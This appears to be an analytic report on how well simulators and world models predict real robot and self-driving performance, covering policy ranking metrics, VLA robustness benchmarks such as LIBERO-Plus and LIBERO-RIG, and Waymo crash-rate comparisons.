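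Compounding errors become a problem again in longer videos, because a video model ordinarily learns to predict each frame from real earlier frames but in use has to rely on its own predictions. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the earlier frames in training with the model's own one-step predictions, much as DAgger trains a policy on states it reaches itself. It keeps frames derived from the real recording in some training steps so that the model does not lose the link between a movement and its effect.

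The evaluation started from the first images of real tests in RoboArena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, and let eight policies act in the video model for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5. It was told to look for video errors in the wrist camera's view and to judge progress from the fixed cameras. If a robot picked up the right object and the object then vanished, the policy could still get credit for the pickup. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

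This is strong evidence that the method can rank these eight policies. Agreement with the leaderboard improved as the number of trials rose, which suggests that the variety of scenes matters. However, the training data came from the same type of robot set-up as RoboArena, so the result may not extend to another robot. A high correlation is also easier to reach with policies that differ widely than with successive versions of the same one. The score runs from 0 to 5 and is not lowered for video errors, so it is not a prediction of how often a robot will finish its task.

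Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, report generating stable videos more than ten minutes long on a single consumer graphics card, for tasks such as handling rope and sweeping up piles of small objects. They too found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. They trained their model on play data, in which the robot handles objects freely instead of following a skilled demonstration. Such data may help because a weak policy will do things that no skilled operator would.

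### How much a choice can lose

A developer who chooses a policy in simulation needs to know how much worse it might perform in reality than the best available policy. Viola calculated this difference in real success rate from the published measures of agreement.

In Viola's example, a team has three policies, A, B and C, and wants to use the best one for each of three tasks. One simulator ranks them correctly on two tasks but, on the third, swaps two policies whose real success rates differ by 20 points, so relying on it loses an average of 6.7 points per task. Relying on a second simulator loses 20 points on every task. Yet both simulators have the same correlation with the real results, 0.954. The team would do better to ignore the second simulator and use C, the best policy on average, for every task, which would lose an average of 16.7 points.

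The two correlations can be equal because the calculation pools all nine success rates. Much of the variation may come from some tasks being easier than others, and a simulator can reproduce that even if its results don't distinguish between any two policies. The choice of policy depends only on the order of the policies within each task. The MMRV does reflect this order. Averaged over tasks as well as policies, it is 0.044 for the first simulator and 0.133 for the second. Both the MMRV and the loss are three times as high for the second simulator.

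Correlation gives only a weak limit on the loss because it works with squared errors. To reverse two policies whose real success rates differ by $g$, a simulator can move each score by $g/2$, which adds only $g^2/2$ to the total squared error. A correlation of $r$ leaves room for a squared error of $1-r^2$ times the total variation in the real results. For $K$ policies on $T$ tasks, that variation is at most $KT/4$, because success rates lie between 0 and 1. If the simulator makes the same mistake on every task, then

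$$T\,\frac{g^2}{2}\le(1-r^2)\,\frac{KT}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\le\sqrt{\frac{K(1-r^2)}{2}} .$$

With five policies and a correlation of 0.95, the loss is at most 49 points. This limit rises with the number of policies, and with 15 or more, a loss of any size is possible even at a correlation of 0.9. For RoboWorld, which has a correlation of 0.989 over eight policies, the formula limits the loss to about 30 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies on the leaderboard.

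The MMRV gives a tighter limit on the loss. If a wrong choice loses $g$ on a task, the best policy and the chosen one each have a violation of at least $g$, provided that the simulator ranks a single policy first. The MMRV averages the violations over $K$ policies, so it is at least $2g/K$, and the loss cannot exceed $K/2$ times the MMRV. In the example, the limits are $1.5\times0.044=0.067$ and $1.5\times0.133=0.200$, which exactly equal the two losses.

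Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. None guarantees that the policies chosen for each task would score within five points of the best choices. Even the highest correlation, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) guaranteed a loss of no more than five points in 7 of the 48 cases where it was reported.

These figures are worst cases over every simulator that could have produced the published number, not expected losses. When Viola added random errors of various sizes to published results, the limit from the correlation was between 31 and 180 times the average loss. The table compares the two for six published tests, in percentage points. WorldGym and Ctrl-World are learned world models. The largest possible loss takes the published real results into account. The last column is the loss from using the policy with the best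 real average for every task.

| Test | Policies | Correlation | Largest possible loss | Actual loss | Loss with one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, Google robot, matched scenes | 6 | 0.941 | 33.5 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| SIMPLER, Google robot, varied scenes | 6 | 0.834 | 49.8 | 19.7 | 9.7 |
| SIMPLER, WidowX robot | 3 | 0.841 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| SIMPLER against AutoEval's trials | 6 | 0.450 | 87.0 | 41.5 | 25.5 |
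| WorldGym | 3 | 0.785 | 44.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Ctrl-World, following instructions | 3 | 0.968 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the six simulators led to small losses. The other two led to large losses, which are real results, and in both cases a team would have done better using one good policy throughout. The correlation of 0.834 for SIMPLER's varied scenes is little indication of this problem, since WorldGym did well with a lower correlation.

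Often a developer has to choose a single policy for all tasks, and a simulator with a perfect MMRV can then lead to the wrong choice. Suppose policy A succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts at one task and 40 per cent at another, while B succeeds on 50 and 60 per cent. A is better on average, by 65 to 55. A simulator that gives A 60 and 10 per cent, and B 50 and 80, ranks the two correctly on each task, so its MMRV is a perfect 0. But B is ahead on its average, by 65 to 35. Viola's example includes a simulator like this, with a perfect MMRV and a correlation of 0.171. Choosing by its results means choosing the worst policy and losing 20 points. For WorldGym, a perfect MMRV would allow a loss of 52 points, while the modest correlation of 0.785 happens to rule out any loss.

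Viola therefore recommends that researchers publish the full tables of real and simulated results, with the number of trials behind each figure. The number of trials often limits what anyone can conclude. In the four sets of real results with published trial counts, the success rates were so uncertain that even a perfect simulator could not have guaranteed a choice within five points of the best.

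### False confidence and false alarms in driving

Tests of automated cars often end in a pass or a fail instead of a success rate, so a simulator can be wrong in two ways. False confidence, when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, can leave a dangerous fault in the car. A false alarm, when the car fails in simulation but passes in reality, wastes engineers' time and may lead them to change software that was working.

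In 2020 Fremont and colleagues took simulated failures to a test track. They specified scenarios in simulation and repeated matching ones with a full-size car, comparing the collisions and the paths that the car took. Few groups can afford to do this often, and some scenarios are too dangerous to stage with real people. Engineers therefore also use tests that are partly real:

- Software-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software in a simulated world with a simulated car.
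- Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real equipment, such as the computer that controls the brakes, and feeds it simulated signals.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves on a track while its software receives images from a simulated world that matches the car's position.
- In mixed-reality testing, the real car uses its real sensors, and software adds virtual objects to their readings.

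The 2025 study that measured the small car's steering also compared all of these approaches except hardware-in-the-loop. The car had a camera and a depth sensor and drove on indoor tracks with obstacles. It ran two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that learned to imitate a driver's steering from about 180,000 real camera images. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

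On an easy course, both systems passed every run in every type of test. The table shows the failures on a harder course, where obstacles stood on and just after a bend, and on a track in a different room.

| System and course | Reality | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
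| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop testing produced false alarms for the end-to-end network on the harder course and missed its failures in the new room. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked too different for it to steer around the obstacles. In the new room, the real background caused the network to fail, but the simulator did not reproduce that background well enough to show this. For the modular system, simulation missed four failures out of eight.

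Those four failures came from errors in the real sensor's estimates of where the obstacles were. When the team gave the planner the obstacles' true positions instead, the real car passed all eight runs, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated depth readings had been more accurate than the real ones. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing could not correct this because it combines the motion of a real car with simulated sensor readings.

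Mixed-reality testing matched the real number of failures in every setting. Part of this agreement comes from the design, since only the virtual obstacles differ from what the real sensors record. The method requires a real car and track, so it cannot replace the thousands of tests a simulator can run overnight.

The samples are small. If the modular system's true failure rate on the harder course had been the same in reality and in simulation, all four failures in the 16 runs would have fallen in one setting or the other about 8 per cent of the time. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent, so the matching counts do not show that mixed reality reproduces the real failure rate. The ablation with true obstacle positions is better evidence, because it identifies the mechanism. The simulator's images were not photorealistic and the car was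 a toy-sized model, which may have made the gap larger than it would be for a commercial simulator and a full-size car.

### What 235 studies measured

In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a review of research on the sim-to-real gap in automated driving tests. They searched 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards and selected 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. About three-quarters proposed a way to reduce it, most often by making the sensors or the traffic more realistic. Nearly all the studies reported some evaluation, and 132 compared simulated results directly with real ones.

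Most evaluations covered only one part of the problem. The review sorts the main measures into four families: sensor readings and perception, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measures from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Safety outcomes were measured in 34 studies, eight of which reported how often the car passed a test or a driver had to take over.

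A study that covers only one family can't show whether a flaw in the simulator matters. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can affect whether it stops before a crossing. Researchers have to trace a flaw from the sensor readings through the driving decisions to the test result. The 61 studies include some of the measurements needed for this, but the review could not determine how many of them traced a flaw all the way through. The review also excludes industry reports that were not peer-reviewed, so companies may have better evidence than the published research suggests.

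Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks of paired runs that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and in reality. An overall rate of agreement can hide missed failures. If 95 of 100 scenarios are easy and the car passes them in both settings, a simulator that misses all five real failures still agrees with reality 95 per cent of the time.

### What paired trials can support

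Ranking policies requires the least agreement between simulation and reality, and it is the use of simulation with the strongest evidence. A team can discard weak policies in a simulator and then test the rest on real robots. If the published success rates were exact, this would save between 21 and 100 per cent of the real trials in seven of the eight robot evaluations that Viola examined, while finding a policy within five points of the best. In the eighth, which compared SIMPLER with AutoEval's trials, it would save none.

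The ranking may not hold for policies or tasks outside the original comparison. On SIMPLER's matched scenes, the loss was 1.7 points with all six policies available, but it would have been 14.2 points with only the least favourable pair for each task. Even if new tasks were a random sample of the same kind as the old ones, Viola's method would need at least 120 tasks to extend a five-point guarantee to them, and the robot evaluations with published tables had at most 17.

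Predicting a success rate requires the simulator to be right about individual attempts, or at least wrong in a consistent way that paired trials can correct. One method that the review of driving studies mentions, Sim2Val, uses control variates. The developer runs $n$ tests in both worlds and a much larger number, $N$, in simulation alone. The estimate starts from the average real result $\bar p_n$ and corrects it for how easy those $n$ tests were in simulation:

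$$\hat p=\bar p_n+\beta\,(\bar y_N-\bar y_n).$$

Suppose the car succeeds in 70 of 100 paired tests in reality and 60 in simulation, and in 55 per cent of 5,000 further simulated tests. The car did better in the paired simulations than in the further ones, so the paired tests were slightly easier than usual. If the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of individual tests is 0.7, the best value of $\beta$ is about 0.65, and the estimated real success rate is 66.7 per cent. Its standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the real tests alone, which is about the same reduction as doubling the number of real tests would give. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 cannot be used in this calculation because it is between the average scores of whole policies, not the outcomes of individual tests. The paired tests must also be a random sample of the conditions that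 the developer cares about.

How much a pass in simulation can be trusted depends on how often the car then fails in reality. In the small-car study, the car passed every simulated run in five of the six combinations of system and course, but it failed seven of the 24 real runs in those five. The team had picked some of the courses for their difficulty, so these results don't estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving, but they show that a simulated pass can be weak evidence until someone checks it in reality.

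It takes many paired passes to show that false passes are rare. If a car passes 60 scenarios in simulation and then all 60 in reality, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of simulation passes in such scenarios are false. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are false would take about 3,000 paired passes without a real failure. A retrained network, a new camera or an updated simulator can change which passes are false, so the developer then has to decide which pairs to run again.

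## Robot control models when the scene or the hardware changes

A robot's hardware can change after its control model is trained. Someone knocks a camera, a gripper pad wears down, or a new computer runs the control loop at a different rate. Since 2025, several groups have simulated changes like these and measured their effect on vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### How developers train and test a VLA

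Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate images to text, and train it further on recordings of robots. *AtomEgo* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 2,659 hours of recordings. About 1,560 hours came from robots, including single arms, pairs of arms and humanoids, and most of the rest were first-person recordings of manual tasks. Because these bodies have different joints, the team mapped every movement to the same list of 80 numbers and excluded from the loss any numbers that a particular body lacked. The model learned to predict the next 50 movements from each observation.

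Many VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, produce such a sequence by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded sequence $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ and teaches the network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from the noise to the recording:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon,\,o)-(A-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $o$ is the robot's observation, and $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the recording in the mix. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions until it reaches a sequence of movements. This is still behaviour cloning, and the loss does not account for how the motors carry out a movement.

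The usual test for robot control models is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, for example by putting a black bowl on a plate. One camera views the scene and another sits on the arm's wrist. The test runs closely resemble the training demonstrations, and the best open models succeed on 93 to 98 per cent of them. The studies below use the same tasks under changed conditions.

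### New views, starting poses and instructions

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus*. They moved the scene camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the workspace or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also changed the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. The table shows the success rates of four models, in per cent.

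| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

The wrist camera explains some of the differences, because its view of the gripper stays the same when the scene camera moves. Three models still succeeded on 43 to 67 per cent of runs when Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's images with black frames. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object had moved, which suggests they had partly memorised where to reach.

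Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, but Fei and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore language. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one suite without an instruction as with one. When the team asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

Later results complicate that conclusion. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. Success rates were 79 to 97 per cent in clean runs and 40 to 63 per cent in perturbed ones. With one distracting clause added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5 per cent of its success rate in clean runs, while five other models kept about 60 to 73 per cent of theirs. A model that ignored its instruction could not fail this way, so OpenVLA-OFT may instead depend on the instruction's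 familiar form without using much of its meaning.

Changes can also do more harm together than separately. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per setting. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}}<\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\cdot\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}} .$$

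If a robot kept 80 per cent of its original success under each change alone, a negative value would mean that it kept less than 64 per cent under both together. The measured values were consistently negative, so testing one change at a time can make a robot seem more robust than it will be when several things change at once.

### Hardware faults that images don't show

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the robot and its set-up, not the tasks. It tests nine models in 881,500 simulated runs, with eleven kinds of change at five levels. The table gives the average success at the middle level for the eight models that completed every suite.

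| Change | Size | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 20°, with distance changed by a factor of 1.2 | 44.8 |
| Scene camera turned in place | 10° | 59.6 |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2 |
| Commands rotated by a calibration error | 10° | 75.2 |
| Scene camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7 |
| Control rate | 50 Hz instead of 20 Hz | 78.6 |
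| Table height | 4 cm | 84.6 |
| Gripper pads | 15% larger or smaller | 84.6 |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0 |
| Strength of commands (actuator gain) | 20% | 90.8 |
| Noise in the arm pose reported to the policy | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1 |

Overall success fell from 93.2 per cent with the original hardware to 91.4 per cent at the mildest level, 76.7 per cent at the middle level and 50.9 per cent at the harshest. The 95 per cent confidence interval at the middle level is 74.2 to 78.9 per cent. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 168,000 runs at that level as independent would have made the interval about twelve times too narrow.

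Training on varied images helped with only some of these changes. Fei and colleagues had trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes. In LIBERO-RIG, it succeeded on 78.7 per cent of runs with a moved camera, averaged over the five levels, compared with 59.0 per cent for the ordinary version. It did no better than the ordinary version with rotated commands (66.3 against 67.3 per cent) or altered control rates (65.3 against 66.1 per cent). It also did no better with a moved wrist camera, because its training had varied only the scene camera.

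Training on varied images teaches a network to produce the same movement when the scene looks different. It does not prepare the network for motors that respond too weakly, which need a different command for the same image. The first image is identical whether or not the motors are faulty, so a policy that relies on that image cannot tell which command is needed. It can correct the error only after later images show the arm off course.

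How quickly the error shrinks depends on whether the commands specify relative movements or target positions. Suppose an arm should move 20 cm, but a calibration error rotates every command by 10 degrees. If the policy issues a series of relative movements without new observations, the arm ends $2\times20\times\sin5^\circ=3.5$ cm from its target. If the policy specifies a target position instead, the arm keeps moving towards it, and correcting the remaining 3.5 cm reduces the error to 0.6 cm. X-VLA, the only model in the study that outputs absolute positions, scored 96.8 per cent with rotated commands, compared with 97.6 per cent normally. But it also differs from the other models in its training data and the length of its action sequences. With a moved scene camera, it scored only 29.5 per cent.

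The control rate mattered far more than Cui and colleagues had predicted. At 5 Hz, rather than the normal 20 Hz, average success was 15.3 per cent. At 20 Hz, the arm completes about 17 per cent of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz, it completes about 64 per cent. In one recorded example, the same eight commands moved the gripper 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz.

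Much of this loss was recoverable without retraining. At 5 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT kept 10 per cent of its normal success. Allowing four times as many steps raised this to 21 per cent, while taking a new observation after every two commands instead of eight raised it to 80 per cent. Losses from delay may also be recoverable without retraining. A lag of 400 milliseconds cut the same model's success from 97 to 1 per cent in a pilot test, but the team left delay out of the benchmark because software can wait for the arm to settle and then plan again. That works in LIBERO because objects stay still while the robot waits.

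Two studies reached different results on errors in the reported arm pose. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui and colleagues found noise of up to 5 cm nearly harmless for most models. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen and colleagues found that similar noise left models with an average of 39 per cent of their clean success. Both studies included OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and both added noise only to the pose reported to the policy. Neither establishes why the results differ. *LIBERO-MOR* used larger orientation errors, 5 to 15 degrees compared with at most 8, and set every model's action sequence to ten steps, while *LIBERO-RIG* kept each model's usual length. Either difference might matter. Cui and colleagues also tested noise in the pose that the motor controller uses, and 2 cm of noise there reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 47 per cent. A faulty joint sensor would corrupt the pose used by both the policy and the controller,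 so their milder result for the policy alone probably understates the danger.

Training on motor faults can help a model handle them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, found that an existing method for visual robustness gained 4.0 points on image faults and nothing on other kinds of perturbation. They trained a model against the action noise that most increased its flow-matching loss, and penalised it for changing its actions when the input changed in irrelevant ways. This raised π0's success rate by 12.6 points across 17 kinds of perturbation.

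### Changes during a task

In the studies above, most changes are in place before the robot moves. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 20 changes that begin during a task, such as moving the target object, blocking the arm's path or interrupting the camera images. These lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points across 17 policies.

Whether a change does more harm before a task or during it depends on what changes. LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video along with its actions, succeeded on 56.7 per cent of runs when the place to put the object had moved before the task, but only 29.2 per cent when it moved during the task. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with success on 6.3 per cent of runs when they came before the task and 60.8 per cent when they came during it. The later camera changes may have done less harm because the robot had already finished the part of the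 task that most needed the scene camera.

To test whether policies use what they see after a disturbance, the researchers froze the images just before it. New images helped OpenVLA-OFT very little when the target object moved, which is when they were most needed. It succeeded on 5.4 per cent of these runs with live images and on none with frozen ones. In undisturbed runs, live images raised its success rate by 51.5 percentage points.

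Replanning more often did not reliably help. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6 per cent when policies carried out their whole planned sequence, 24.1 when they replanned halfway through, and 19.2 when they replanned after an eighth. Pausing worked much better for four of the five policies. It raised π0.5's success rate from 73.8 to 92.7 per cent, close to its undisturbed 93.3, perhaps because several of the disturbances end on their own. However, pausing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.7 points.

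The benchmark's largest drop in scores under combined changes may be an artefact. Five models scored 70 to 99 per cent under each of two changes alone, but only 9 to 13 per cent under both together. The test set has eight tasks, so a model that always completed one and never the others would score 12.5 per cent. Such similar scores from very different models suggest that the combination may have made most tasks impossible.

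### Recovering from a moved camera

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that a new camera view leaves a model's ability to control the arm intact and merely distorts the visual features that reach it. They tested this on π0.5, which succeeded on 48.5 per cent of LIBERO runs from new viewpoints. Their smallest correction rescales and shifts each visual feature,

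$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta,$$

where $F$ holds the features and $\odot$ multiplies them one by one. The features have 2,048 dimensions, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ contain only 4,096 adjustable numbers. After training on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, success rose to 87.1 per cent. Adjusting 4.7 million numbers inside the image encoder raised it to 90.8, slightly more than the 90.3 per cent that the team achieved by adjusting 467 million across the whole model.

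This is good evidence that a small visual correction can restore performance lost to a known camera change. But somebody has to notice that the camera has moved and demonstrate each task again. Li and colleagues also assume in their theory that the right action stays the same, which is true when a camera moves but not when the motors change.

Robustness to camera changes appears much harder to carry over to new tasks than obstacle avoidance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks under five kinds of disturbance. The training raised average success on those other tasks from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from avoiding obstacles, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. With camera changes, it rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent.

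Broader training can also make a model worse at some tasks. In a pilot, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly altered cameras. The model became more robust to camera changes on two suites, but its success rate on the long tasks fell to 69 per cent even with the original camera. The faults that aren't visible in images reduced its performance as much as before.

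### Physical robots and the Mercedes-Benz trial

Physical trials are much slower. LIBERO-RIG needed 107,000 runs for each model that completed every suite, which would take one real arm 74 days of continuous operation at one run a minute. Real tests are therefore much smaller, and small samples cannot distinguish similar policies. If a robot succeeds on 18 of 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. A team would need about 200 attempts under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent.

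Tests on real robot arms give the adaptation results some support. Li and colleagues gave an arm one demonstration from a new camera position for each of five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They describe consistent success on all five and report a success rate of 90.7 per cent after adaptation with imperfect demonstrations, but they don't give the rate for each task or the number of attempts. Guo and colleagues compared their method with π0 on a real FR5 arm under four types of perturbation. Their method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher after training on 25 demonstrations and 30 points higher after training on 100, so the advantage may shrink as a developer collects more data for a task.

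In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This is stronger evidence that the models can handle real parts than a simulated score would be, because the friction and motors were real rather than modelled. The precision of the success rate depends on the number of attempts, with a confidence interval of about 90 to 98 per cent if there were 100 and about 95 to 97 per cent if there were 1,000.

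The factory figure is close to what VLAs achieve in LIBERO when nothing changes. Engineers can also keep conditions constant on a production line by fixing the cameras and lighting, checking the calibration, and presenting known parts in known places. Known parts seem to matter a great deal. In two physical tests described above, Google DeepMind's trials with edited scenes and the comparison of five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, unfamiliar objects reduced success more than any other change.

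A controlled workplace could therefore account for most of the difference between 96 per cent and the much lower scores under perturbation, but the comparison can't prove this because the robots, models and tasks all differ. A direct test would measure the same humanoid on its usual line, then again after moving a camera by 10 degrees, introducing a new part or sending the robot to another factory. Even a 96 per cent success rate may be too low for unattended work, since a robot handling 120 parts an hour would fail about five times an hour.

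### How realistic the perturbations are

Which faults look worst in a benchmark depends partly on how large its designers made each change, and no common scale relates a percentage of motor noise to degrees of camera rotation. Guo and colleagues call actions the most fragile part of a vision-language-action model because action noise of 2.5 per cent of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 5 per cent cut it to zero. In *LIBERO-MOR*, visual faults did more harm than action faults. Models kept 55 per cent of their success rate without faults under visual faults and 61 per cent under action faults.

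Some perturbations also mix likely events with unlikely ones. *LIBERO-RIG* makes gripper pads both smaller and larger, but wear only makes them smaller. When Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations, smaller pads barely reduced success, while the largest pads cut it to between 37 and 72 per cent of its usual level. In about 5 per cent of runs with altered cameras, an object the task required never appeared in view. Cui and colleagues do not claim that even their mildest perturbation levels match the drift of real robots.

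Overall scores depend just as much on how often each condition occurs. Chen and colleagues gave their 22 perturbations equal weight and note that a workplace with frequent communication delays would need different weights. The LIBERO-RIG averages show how much this matters. Suppose a robot spends 90 per cent of its time as installed, 9 per cent at the mildest level of change and 1 per cent at the middle level. Its expected success rate is

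$$0.90\times93.2+0.09\times91.4+0.01\times76.7=92.9$$

per cent. Giving the five levels equal weight yields 72.5 per cent from the same measurements. To choose between such figures, a developer would need maintenance records that show how far cameras, calibration and control rates drift on working robots, and how long the faults last before somebody repairs them.

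## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

A driverless taxi fleet encounters roadworks, storms and school buses as often as they occur where it drives, whereas the designers of robot benchmarks have to choose how much weight to give each condition. The driving produces two kinds of public record: crash rates, which are compared with those of human drivers over millions of miles, and recalls and investigations, which describe particular failures and sometimes include the company's explanation of the cause. Most records of both kinds concern Waymo, a sister company of Google.

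### Waymo's crash rates

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash counts come from reports that every operator of automated vehicles must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo compares them with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

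| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

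Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance could easily have made it two or five. Waymo uses the exact Poisson method to calculate 95 per cent confidence intervals for its rates. If $X$ is the number of crashes and $\lambda$ its true average, the limits are the values for which

$$\Pr(X\ge 3\mid\lambda_{\text{low}})=\Pr(X\le 3\mid\lambda_{\text{high}})=0.025 .$$

They come to 0.6 and 8.8 crashes. If the benchmark of 58 is right, the reduction in serious crashes is between about 85 and 99 per cent. The same calculation gives 79 to 85 per cent for crashes with any injury.

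The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo, because an independent study described below found that Waymo's cars rarely hit other vehicles from behind, though unexpected braking by the Waymo may have contributed to some.

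Two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo introduced most of these methods. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's summary of that paper gives reductions of 96 per cent for injury crashes at intersections and 92 per cent for those involving pedestrians. The current figures, which cover almost five times as many miles, are nearly the same.

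### Doubts about the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote these studies and chose which outcomes to measure. The company defends the studies by citing peer review and the crash reports behind its counts, which anyone can download from NHTSA and match to Waymo's list. Operators must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects that reports are missing.

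A stronger reply came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted crashes serious enough that police would normally record them. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing only for chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often.

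IIHS and Waymo report different results for San Francisco. IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent there, compared with 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 76 per cent in Phoenix. By Waymo's count of injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities, at 90 per cent. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may explain the low IIHS figure. If police in one city record fewer minor crashes between human drivers, the human crash rate there appears lower than it is. The studies also cover different periods and count different crashes, so the discrepancy doesn't show that either result is wrong. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers' rate, but the sample was relatively small.

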